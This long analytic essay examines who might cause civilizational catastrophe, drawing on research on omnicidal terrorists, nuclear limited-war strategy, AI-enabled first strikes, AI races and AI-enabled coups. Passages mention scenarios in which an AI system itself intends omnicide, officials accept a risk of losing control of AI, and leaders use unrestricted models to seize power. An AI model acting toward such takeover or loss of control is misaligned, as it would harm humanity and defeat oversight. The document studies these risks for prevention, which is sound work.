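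- rogue states, which are unlikely to want extinction but might impose a permanent worldwide tyranny.

Torres thinks idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous type. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had hoped to kill far more, and Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button. In 2004, after a long zoning dispute, a Colorado welder named Marvin Heemeyer drove an armored bulldozer through building after building in a nearby town. He then shot himself, and nobody else died. Torres uses him as a model for someone who might want to wreck civilization without wanting to kill anyone.

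We can only guess what these attackers would have done with a power they never had. A person who hates a school or a town council might be unwilling to kill strangers on other continents, and we can't know how often such hatred would extend to everyone. Their cases do show that some people will plan destruction carefully while expecting to die.

The historical record is thinner for groups. Torres found no notable group that combined suicide with omnicide. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, believing that they would board an alien spacecraft, but they did not try to kill the rest of humanity. The Islamic State looked forward to a final war but expected its own side to win. Torres warns that the ingredients of a fully omnicidal ideology already exist and that environmental crises could encourage apocalyptic movements. That is a reason to watch for such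 a group, but it does not show how soon one might appear.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated what these agents aim to do from why they want to do it. There are four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, starting worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Aims can vary largely independently of motives. One radical environmentalist may want humans to go extinct, while another, such as the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, wants to bring down industrial society and have people live more simply.

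An attacker's aim affects what they have to accept. Someone who tries to cause human extinction has to accept their own death, but someone who starts a world war may hope to survive it. Classing both as "omnicidal terrorists" in a threat model would obscure the fact that the second attacker still has something to lose.

### Ideologies that could unite a group

For much the same reason as Bostrom, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider it almost certain in *Existential Terrorism* that at least a handful of people want to exterminate humanity. They worry less about these people than Bostrom's argument might suggest, because a lone individual would currently find it much harder than a group to cause such harm. A group usually needs a shared motive. People join extremist movements because of family ties, love affairs or a taste for excitement, but few would go along with ending the world for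 such reasons. The remaining motive is ideology, of which Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three plausible kinds.

The first, cathartic utopianism, holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It appears in extreme forms of major religions, in some new religious movements and in some groups devoted to UFOs. Most believers expect God or some other power to bring about the apocalypse and are content to prepare for it. Only those who think they must start it themselves are dangerous. This distinction matters because passive belief is common. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050.

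Extreme environmentalists see humanity, or at least civilization, as a disease of the planet. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would make millions of people die. Taken literally, this means he would accept any cost, but it was easy to say because the scenario was hypothetical. Other people who want humanity to disappear reject violence, including the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which also opposes coercion.

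Strong negative utilitarianism, the third kind, is the view that human life should be ended to end suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had explicitly adopted it, so for now it is an argument in moral philosophy that someone might one day act on.

Many believers in a cleansing catastrophe expect a chosen few to survive it. Aum Shinrikyo taught that its members would be among the survivors of the coming war, and the radical environmental group RISE planned to repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own. Such people are willing to see civilization end, and they may be just as dangerous as those who expect to die with it. But they are easier to discourage, because evidence that nobody would survive could turn them against the plan.

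### Catastrophes that nobody in particular wanted

Looking for people who want to end humanity can miss other ways it could end. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies possible AI catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. An omnicide may be unintentional, or it may be intended by states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or an AI system itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first that applies.

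Their test for intention is broad enough that someone who means to kill part of the population but kills nearly everyone has committed intentional omnicide, much as the law holds a murderer responsible for bystanders who die in the same attack. In their scenarios for states and institutions, the leaders want security or victory. In the first, governments program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and each response sets off another until a world war kills almost everybody. In the second, a robotics company at war with governments makes a vaccine for its own staff and then releases the disease, hoping to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip.

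Only the scenario for individuals depends on people who want to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman imagine small groups that use AI assistants to rehearse an attack in realistic simulations until they have removed the likely points of failure. Some want to punish humanity for past atrocities or end its suffering, some enjoy the feeling of power, and others want to clear the way for AI to replace us. That last motive could become more common as AI systems become more capable, though we can't learn from a scenario whether it will.

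The classification counts apocalyptic individuals, the attackers the second position describes, as one of five ways AI could contribute to human extinction. A government that guarded only against them would remain exposed to the other four.

### Degrees of willingness

Few people fall clearly inside or outside the apocalyptic residual. We can grade their willingness by how much personal harm they would accept, how large an increase in the chance of catastrophe they would demand in return, and whether they want extinction or only collapse.

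People differ in how much personal harm they would accept for a project with catastrophic aims. Some would only give money in secret, others would go to prison or die, and the most extreme would let their families suffer and die as well. A cautious billionaire may do more damage than a fanatic with no money, so the most willing person is not always the most dangerous. These differences also affect which threats might work, since someone who would risk a fortune but not their life may stop if the penalty becomes severe enough.

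Some people would act only if their own contribution decided the outcome, while others would make a large sacrifice to raise the chance of catastrophe very slightly. The earlier rule for when an actor tries can show how much rarer the second group should be. Here p is how much the attempt increases the chance of catastrophe, while C stays at 1,000 and k at 1. For an attacker who expects to die with probability 0.9, B had to exceed 1,802 when the attempt added 50 percentage points. If the attempt adds only one percentage point, B must exceed 90,100. For a secret donor who puts the danger to themselves at one in a thousand, B has to exceed only 200 for the same one-point increase.

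People can help bring about a catastrophe, for example by donating, without being nearly committed enough to die for the cause. A survey limited to those who would die for it would miss these donors. Counting everyone who wishes humanity ill would greatly exaggerate the number of people prepared to attack.

### The need for accomplices

The large-numbers calculation is about whether one willing and skilled person exists, but many attacks would take several people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković expects that even a Type-1 vulnerability would probably require some minimum number of actors and some coordination among them.

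Suppose a plan needs five skilled people who all want the result. If there are 3 million skilled people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five such people exist is about 18 percent, compared with 95 percent for at least one. With 30,000 skilled people, the chance that five exist is less than one in a billion. The five would also have to find each other without approaching anyone who might inform the police.

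Assuming that groups form by chance makes them look rarer than they are. A persuasive leader can recruit people who had no such wish before, and can hide the purpose of the work from some of them. Still, the need for help is a substantial obstacle, which supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's conclusion that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term.

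Institutions can use the same obstacle as a safeguard. If one official in a thousand would misuse a catastrophic weapon, giving a single official control of it creates a one-in-a-thousand risk. If using the weapon requires the agreement of at least three of five independently chosen officials, the risk falls to about one in 100 million. The calculation fails if the officials share an ideology or if one of them can intimidate the rest.

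Outside such institutions, AI might remove much of the need for accomplices. An accomplice supplies knowledge, labor and time, and a capable AI system could supply some of each to a person whom no colleague would help. In the example, cutting the required number of people from five to one raises the chance from 18 to 95 percent, even though the number who want destruction stays the same. The attacker would also no longer need the financiers and organizers whom Trager and Zagorcheva hoped to deter, and fewer people might lose their nerve or talk.

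This is an inference about what AI could do, and its strength depends on the attack. Some work still requires physical labor, money and access to places that an AI system can't enter. A system that refuses dangerous requests, or a provider that notices them, would restore part of the obstacle that reluctant human accomplices used to pose.

### Whether the residual can shrink or grow

Bostrom doubts that it would help much to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to devastate civilization. He suggests that halving it might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because we don't know how many attackers it would take. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the original number would have been enough and half of it would not. The uncertainty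 spans three to six orders of magnitude, or about 10 to 20 doublings. If the original residual was large enough for the whole range, halving it helps in only one of those doublings, which gives the 5 to 10 percent.

Lowering the rate reduces the risk proportionally more while few people have the skill. In the earlier calculation, halving the rate cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.5 percent among 30,000 skilled people, but from 95 percent to 78 percent among 3 million. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first years of a dangerous technology, when it may still require special equipment. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could then meaningfully reduce the risk and allow time to prepare other defenses.

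Bostrom argues that, in the long term, only extremely effective preventive policing could protect a world with a Type-1 vulnerability. He describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers intervene before an attack. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots stay in power, and he does not conclude that governments should build it.

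Ćirković objects that surveillance and repression might enlarge the residual, the group of people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young physicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual. New policing could then create more such people, which would seem to justify still more policing.

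His evidence is a novel and a body of writing about totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would have to be large to make effective surveillance counterproductive by this measure. Suppose a system stops 90 percent of the three expected attackers in the earlier example. The chance that at least one gets through falls from 95 to 26 percent. If repression doubles the number of attackers, the chance is 45 percent, and only a tenfold increase would cancel the benefit completely. A smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a less effective system. If the system stops half of all attackers but repression doubles their number, people lose their privacy and the risk is the same as before.

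## Limited use in nuclear strategy

People who hold either of the first two positions usually assume that anyone who used a weapon of mass destruction would bring ruin on themselves. In the 1950s, nuclear strategists began to ask whether a government could use such a weapon on a small scale and face only a small response. The question mattered in practice because the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had announced in January 1954 that the United States would rely mainly on its power to retaliate massively, at places of its own choosing. This policy was cheaper than keeping large armies around the Soviet bloc, and the threat was believable as long as the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities.

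As Soviet bombers and missiles improved, the American threat of all-out retaliation became harder to believe. If Soviet troops seized a border town, a president who carried out the threat would lose New York, and Soviet leaders might reasonably guess that no president would do that. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling adds that such a threat can make things worse if it fails to deter. An enemy who has decided to ignore it has every reason to begin with an all-out attack, because a smaller one would bring the same punishment.

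### Wars with limits

Two American books published in 1957 proposed limited war as a solution. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, argued that the United States should prepare to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons, sparing some targets and leaving time for diplomacy. In *Limited War*, the political scientist Robert Osgood put more emphasis on war aims. He argued that governments could keep a war limited if they fought for specific objectives that did not require their full effort, as the United States had eventually done in Korea.

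Limits work only if both sides recognize them. "No nuclear weapons" is easy to recognize, but "only small ones, and only near the front" leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as small. Schelling thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons mattered largely because everybody could see it. Kissinger himself soon came to favor stronger conventional forces.

### The stability-instability paradox

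A government that feels safe from nuclear war may be more willing to fight conventional wars, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) describes two rivals with both kinds of weapons. If they make nuclear war less likely, for example by building forces that can survive a first strike, they feel safer fighting conventional wars and fight more of them. The British writer Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea clearly in 1956, but strategists usually credit Glenn Snyder, who discussed it in 1965.

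Snyder was less sure of this argument than many who cite him. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that he immediately added that "one could argue precisely the opposite." If both sides know they would survive a first strike, they can escalate gradually instead of firing everything at once. Small attacks could then lead in stages to nuclear war, and fear of that might discourage the small attacks as well.

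Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reports that many analysts see the paradox in current rivalries, including the one between India and Pakistan. The two countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later. The fighting stayed conventional and local. Pakistan may have been more willing to start it because it had nuclear weapons, and both governments may then have contained it because the other side had them too, so the case fits both halves of Snyder's remark.

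### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. Normally a threat has to be firm, because a government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it may not. But an uncertain threat can still work when the outcome is partly outside the government's control. In a crisis, forces go on alert, officers react faster to false alarms, and each side is more likely to misread the other. A Soviet leader who did not expect the Americans to start a nuclear war on purpose could still worry that a crisis would end in one. Getting through one crisis safely wouldn't show that the next would be safe.

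A limited war therefore does damage and also raises the risk of a general war. Schelling calls pressure from this kind of risk "the threat that leaves something to chance." He gives the example of a government that threatens an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of general war. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, perhaps because its forces have too much momentum to stop, the government still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

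Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out war, and that a disputed territory is worth 60 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. Nobody will believe that the defender would accept a loss of 1,000 to save 60. A one-in-twenty chance of the same war is an expected loss of 50, which the defender might accept and the attacker would not. But if the territory is worth 80 to the attacker, both sides are willing to run that risk, and threatening it does not stop the attack.

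The contest then depends on nerve. A government can't raise the risk just by announcing that its readiness for all-out war has gone from 2 percent to 7 percent. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can keep control, such as sending more troops, widening the war or introducing a new weapon. Schelling suggests that a side losing a limited war might deliberately keep the risk of all-out war above zero. A single nuclear explosion on enemy territory could do this. The enemy would suffer the damage and also have to fear what might happen next.

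Leaders still make choices during brinkmanship. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) develops Schelling's idea by examining the sources of risk, which include lapses in leaders' self-control as well as accidents. One contribution to H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023) concludes from this that the success of brinkmanship depends on the character and state of mind of individual leaders. This makes the risk harder to estimate than the failure rate of a radar system, because one frightened or angry person can change it.

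### The escalation ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist, gave the best-known description of how a war might escalate. *On Escalation* (1965) sets out a ladder of 44 rungs, beginning with a political crisis and ending with what Kahn called spasm war, in which both sides fire everything they have without control. More than half of the rungs come after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kahn wanted to show that leaders could still choose to pause, bargain or de-escalate after that point.

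He also discussed escalation dominance, an advantage at one level of fighting that discourages the enemy from taking the war there. The image of a ladder is helpful but a little misleading, because neither government controls the escalation alone, and the two may disagree about which level they have reached.

A short example shows how they can reach the top without either of them wanting to. Two governments take turns to escalate, and each step carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, after which all-out war follows whatever the leaders want. Backing down would cost either government 150. One more step has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the government whose turn it is takes the step. After five steps, the chance that they have lost control is

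P(losing control) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41

The cumulative chance grows from 10 percent after one step to 41 percent after five. A government that foresaw all five steps would back down at the start, losing 150 rather than facing an expected loss of about 410. A government that looks only one step ahead keeps going. Its reasoning at the fifth step is the same as at the first, because the earlier risks are over and backing down still means losing 150.

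Neither government accepts a catastrophic cost, in the sense of acting while believing that catastrophe will probably follow. Each correctly believes that its next step has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and even a 41 percent chance would not make disaster probable. A leader can therefore use a nuclear weapon without accepting catastrophe, and catastrophe can still follow. The same could be true of limited attacks that use AI.

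The result depends on the risk at each step and on how many steps the governments take. If the risk is 2 percent per step, the overall chance of losing control after five steps is about 10 percent. If it is 20 percent per step, the overall chance is 67 percent. If there is an even chance after each step that the next government will back down, the overall chance falls from 41 percent to about 18 percent. Much of the dispute over limited nuclear war is about the risk per step and the number of steps, which nobody has been able to measure.

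### Schlesinger's options

Until the 1970s, the main American war plan gave the president very few limited options. The State Department's history of the review that changed this, *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, reproduces the officials' finding that the plan contained five attack options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had plans for more limited strikes, but no national policy explained what such strikes were supposed to achieve.

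Defense Secretary James Schlesinger signed the review and sent it to the National Security Council in July 1973, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). President Nixon approved the new policy, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, on January 17, 1974. Under this policy, the United States would try to end a war on acceptable terms at the lowest feasible level of fighting. Limited strikes would leave important enemy targets standing, so that the enemy still had something to lose and time to reconsider. In his annual report that March, *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) said the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender." Critics answered that he was making nuclear war easier to contemplate.

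Kissinger, by then national security adviser, worried that the options were too weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?* quotes a memorandum in which he warned that a mild strike might lead the enemy to persevere, reply in kind, or both. He wanted any nuclear use to have a decisive military effect. This is a difficulty for the theory, because a strike large enough to change the course of a battle is also harder for the enemy to recognize as limited.

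Nuclear strikes that officials called limited could be very large. In the war game SCYLLA III-73, the American side used 54 nuclear weapons in Iran to stop a Soviet invasion. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes an optimistic memorandum from January 1974, which presented such use as a signal that could avoid a wider war. Some later officials were less confident. One commented, in a document published by the National Security Archive, that the United States had a doctrine for limited nuclear war but seemed to lack some of the defenses that would make it practical.

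### Whether Russia plans limited use

The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review attributed a similar idea to Russia. It warned that Moscow might mistakenly expect limited first use of nuclear weapons to end a war on favorable terms, an approach American commentators call "escalate to de-escalate." Russian military writers had discussed using them this way since the late 1990s. Skeptics reply that articles in military journals are not government policy.

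The current official text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Putin approved on November 19, 2024. People who suspect a plan for limited use can point to several parts of it:

- Paragraph 4 lists among Russia's aims, if a war breaks out, preventing escalation and ending the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia and its allies.
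- Paragraph 16 makes it a principle to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.
- Paragraph 21 allows the president to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, has decided to, or has done so. Such a message would be useful with a strike meant as a signal.

But paragraph 5 calls nuclear use "an extreme and compelled measure," and no paragraph describes a small strike to end a war. Paragraph 4 resembles Nixon's 1974 memorandum, which also set the goal of ending a war on acceptable terms. The American government then planned limited strikes to meet that goal. The Russian government could have done the same, but its war plans are secret and the published text doesn't show whether it did.

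Russia has widened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to a nuclear response if a conventional attack threatened "the very existence of the state." The new doctrine requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* interprets this as a deliberate lowering of the threshold and a move to offensive nuclear deterrence. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, agrees that the declared threshold is lower, but argues that the aim is intimidation and sees no greater danger of nuclear use in Ukraine. The Russian state news agency TASS maintains that nuclear weapons remain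 a last resort.

Schelling's theory helps explain why readers can't tell from the text which of these readings is right. A government that wants its enemies to fear losing control of a conflict gains from vagueness whether or not it has a plan for limited nuclear use, so Russia would have reason to publish much the same document either way.

### Ball, Jervis and the strategists' replies

The Australian strategist Desmond Ball gave the most practical objection to limited nuclear war in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). To keep a war limited, leaders have to know what is happening, give orders that reach their forces, and communicate with the enemy. Nuclear strikes would damage the equipment they need to do this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, Ball thought that only airborne command posts would survive, and that they could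 operate for about three days before the crews tired, the engine oil ran out and there was nowhere left to land. He concluded that leaders who understood this would not dare to start even a small nuclear attack, and that the United States should put more effort into conventional deterrence.

If Ball was right, the risk rises with each step as communications fail. If it is 5 percent at the first step and then 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the chance of losing control over the five steps is about 71 percent, even though the first step is less risky than it was at a constant 10 percent.

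Better communications would partly answer Ball's objection, but not that of Robert Jervis, an American political scientist. *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) criticizes the Carter administration's policy, developed from Schlesinger's options, of trying to deny the Soviet Union victory at every level of fighting. Jervis thought this treated nuclear war too much like conventional war, in which the side with better forces usually wins. When either side can destroy the other at any moment, an advantage at one level gives little protection, and the side willing to run more risk may prevail with weaker forces.

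Defenders of limited options reply that an enemy might use a nuclear weapon whatever American critics think of limited nuclear use, and the president would then have to decide how to respond. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes four choices: escalate, reduce the fighting without giving up the objective, concede the issue, or carry on as before. The argument for escalating is that the enemy used the weapon because it believed it cared more about the dispute than the United States did and expected the United States to back down, and that a stronger response might correct this mistake. This could well work, but the enemy may reason the same way about the American response, in which case the two governments would be following the five steps in the example.

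The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) adds that reporters, academics and officials commenting on a recent war listed many reasons it might turn nuclear but often left out the reasons for caution. It fears that political leaders who hear only the first set of reasons will make worse decisions. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) also wants the United States and its allies to get better at influencing an adversary's calculations once a war has begun. As in peacetime, the adversary would have to believe it would be better off stopping.

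These replies make a reasonable case for giving a president more choices than 2,500 warheads or nothing, but a much weaker case that the risk at each step is small. Cimbala (2012) observes in *On Nuclear War* that controlling a nuclear war got little attention in Cold War policy debate because the debate was so divided between people interested only in deterrence and people interested in actual use.

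### What happened in war games

In June 1983, several hundred American officers and officials began a secret game called Proud Prophet, which tested NATO's existing war plans. Schelling, who had suggested the game, directed the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions through stand-ins so the other players would not know they were involved.

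*Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's journal War Room, describes what followed. The Soviet team attacked Bonn with a biological weapon, then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When Soviet forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons and the front stabilized, but both sides then used larger ones. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strikes on military targets also hit cities. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, and the simulated deaths in the game totaled half a billion.

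American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after limited strikes. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, recalled that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. The result is troubling because senior people followed real plans and reached an outcome that neither side wanted. However, Americans played the Soviet side, and the Pentagon censored most of the official report, so public accounts depend heavily on participants.

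That November, NATO's Able Archer exercise followed a similar course. A simulated limited nuclear attack failed to stop the enemy, and a much larger one followed. Documents from the National Security Archive show that NATO held the exercise to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence of what leaders would choose.

Players in earlier games were often more cautious. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of 26 American games held between 1958 and 1972 to study why participants decided against nuclear weapons. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) reports that players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, concern for reputation in eight and ethical reasons in only three. The designers of one game made small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe as they could, but the players still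 did not see how using them would deter further attack.

Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also wants more detail about the scenarios. Holding back in a crisis over Poland is not surprising if the scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene. In any case, a game in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon can't show whether limited use would have stayed limited.

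Who plays also affects the results. Many of the people at RAND, which ran such games in the 1950s, had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few of them took nuclear war lightly, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). Their thinking also depended on whether they saw such a war as possible, probable or almost inevitable. Pauly found officials more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games. All players know that nobody will really die. *Politically Unthinkable* adds that nuclear scenarios leave out how politically difficult it would be for a government to use nuclear weapons.

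Still, games have sometimes been good guides. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis on how realistic the games were. The Hoover Institution notes that the Sigma games of the 1960s correctly projected that American bombing in Vietnam would fail and that the war would be long and costly. Games are useful for finding ways a plan can fail, and Proud Prophet is a good reason to distrust any plan that depends on the enemy stopping after a limited strike. But we can't tell from a single game whether such a plan would fail one time in ten or nine times in ten.

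### No nuclear use since 1945

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons made states very cautious, held that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero, according to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical essay on his work in The National Interest. The record is consistent with his view, but also with considerable danger. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 percent every year, there would be a 44 percent chance of seeing none in 81 years. At 3 percent a year, the chance would be about 8 percent. The record therefore makes a high annual risk unlikely, but does little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. An annual risk of 1 percent would make a nuclear attack more likely than not over the next 81 years.

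Nuclear-armed states have also never fought a limited nuclear war with each other, so history offers no evidence on whether one would stay limited. The United States used its bombs in 1945 against a country that had no nuclear weapons. Since then, leaders have faced many situations in which a small nuclear strike might have helped them, and have always decided against it. Pauly's players suggest that fear of retaliation was a large part of the reason. If so, a government that became confident it could keep a nuclear war small would have less reason not to start one.

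## AI users who expect to escape the cost

The third position on motive is that the gravest danger comes from people who want to live and win, and believe they can do both. Bostrom worried about such people as well as about the apocalyptic residual. In what he calls a Type-2a vulnerability, technology lets powerful actors devastate civilization and their circumstances give them an incentive to do it. Their motives can be quite normal, such as fear of an enemy.

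Normal motives matter because they are common. A very rare motive poses little danger while only nine states have nuclear weapons. But if some new technology made a first strike so attractive that one leader in ten would launch it, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one of the nine would, and looking for fanatics among them would do little to reduce it.

### A first strike that looks safe

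A safe first strike is an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. Before then, Bostrom notes, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped a great deal because it was practically impossible to destroy them all at once. Other ways of protecting a force had drawbacks. Keeping bombers always in the air was expensive and risked accidents, and a large number of missiles in hardened silos could give their owner a first-strike ability of its own.

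Bostrom then imagines that the technology had turned out a little differently, so that submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion destroyed other nuclear weapons over a much wider area. The side that struck first would survive relatively unscathed and the other side would be destroyed, so mutual fear could easily start a war that neither wanted.

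The rule for when an actor tries shows how fear does this. An attack looks better than waiting if pB > (q − r)C + k, where r is the chance of suffering the catastrophe anyway. Suppose p is still 0.5, C is 1,000 and k is 1. If retaliation is 90 percent likely and the enemy has a 1 percent chance of attacking first, the right-hand side is 891, and only a leader who valued victory at more than 1,782 would strike. If new technology cuts the chance of retaliation to 5 percent, the right-hand side falls to 41, and a leader who values victory at 10 still would not strike. But the enemy has the same technology. If the leader now puts the chance of an enemy attack at 10 percent, the right-hand side is −49, and striking looks better even to someone who places no value on victory.

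AI might supply the missing technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses systems that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, shoot down missiles that survived a first strike, or confuse an enemy about what was happening. It distinguishes these from weapons that would make a country much stronger without protecting it from nuclear retaliation. A cyberweapon that wrecked an enemy's power grid, for example, would leave the enemy's submarines able to retaliate.

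The technology would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines, any one of which could destroy the attacker's cities, and that AI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of them. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. At 99 percent per submarine it is still about 10 percent. A leader who values victory at 10 and feels no threat from the enemy would need about 99.96 percent. (The sum treats the ten hunts as independent. A single flaw in the method could save all ten submarines.)

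Submarines may stay hidden from any AI system, but a leader who believes the system can find them may still expect to escape retaliation. Nobody could test the whole system without starting the war, and officials whose careers depend on it may report the more favorable estimate of how well it works. A leader who is right about the submarines could still misjudge the other consequences of an attack. Bostrom mentions that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the possibility that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A first strike might therefore have starved the attacker's own population even if it disarmed the enemy.

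### Racing for a decisive advantage

A country might also hope to become so powerful through AI that nobody could punish it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Some people who expect AI to provide this advantage conclude that their country should race to build such AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country should not race even if it considers only its own interests. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

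The argument for racing can be modeled as a game between two countries. If neither races, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but they help show what happens when racing also endangers everybody.

Suppose each country that races does expected damage of 1.5 to both countries, because it takes less care to keep its AI under control. Racing alone now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the other country is already racing, joining in brings −1 and holding back brings −1.5. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think governments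 can influence what their rivals do.

If a government trusts its engineers and puts the damage at 0.1 instead of 1.5, racing looks better to it in both cases. The two governments could agree about everything else, including how bad a catastrophe would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the prize is smaller than the racers think, but the racers will still act on what they believe.

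The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to weigh a risk of this sort because some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk below this. Bostrom thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb even if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study.

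With today's population of about 8 billion, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, compared with 24,000 at Compton's limit. A leader who counts only their own loss arrives at a much smaller number. Under the rule, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, and anyone who values success at more than 22 will accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative were losing to a rival. If three countries each took a 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 27 percent.

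### Seizing power or keeping it

People use "AI misuse" for two different dangers. Someone who is weak today, such as a terrorist, might gain the means to do enormous damage, or someone already powerful might gain control over everybody else. For example, a president could use AI to take over the rest of the government, or the head of an AI company could use its systems to take over a country.

AI safety researchers who draw this distinction complain that much work on misuse addresses only terrorists. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may stop an ordinary customer, but the head of the company may be entitled to use a version that refuses nothing. Letting many people know what the company's systems can do and how it uses them would be a better safeguard against that person. Refusals could still help somewhat, since a plotter would have to obtain the unrestricted version and a colleague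 might ask why. Some safeguards against one kind of misuse may make the other worse.

Coup plotters have good reason to fear failure, which usually ends in prison or death. They also depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because military and security commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people could block a coup by refusing to take part, and a plotter might reasonably expect to succeed.

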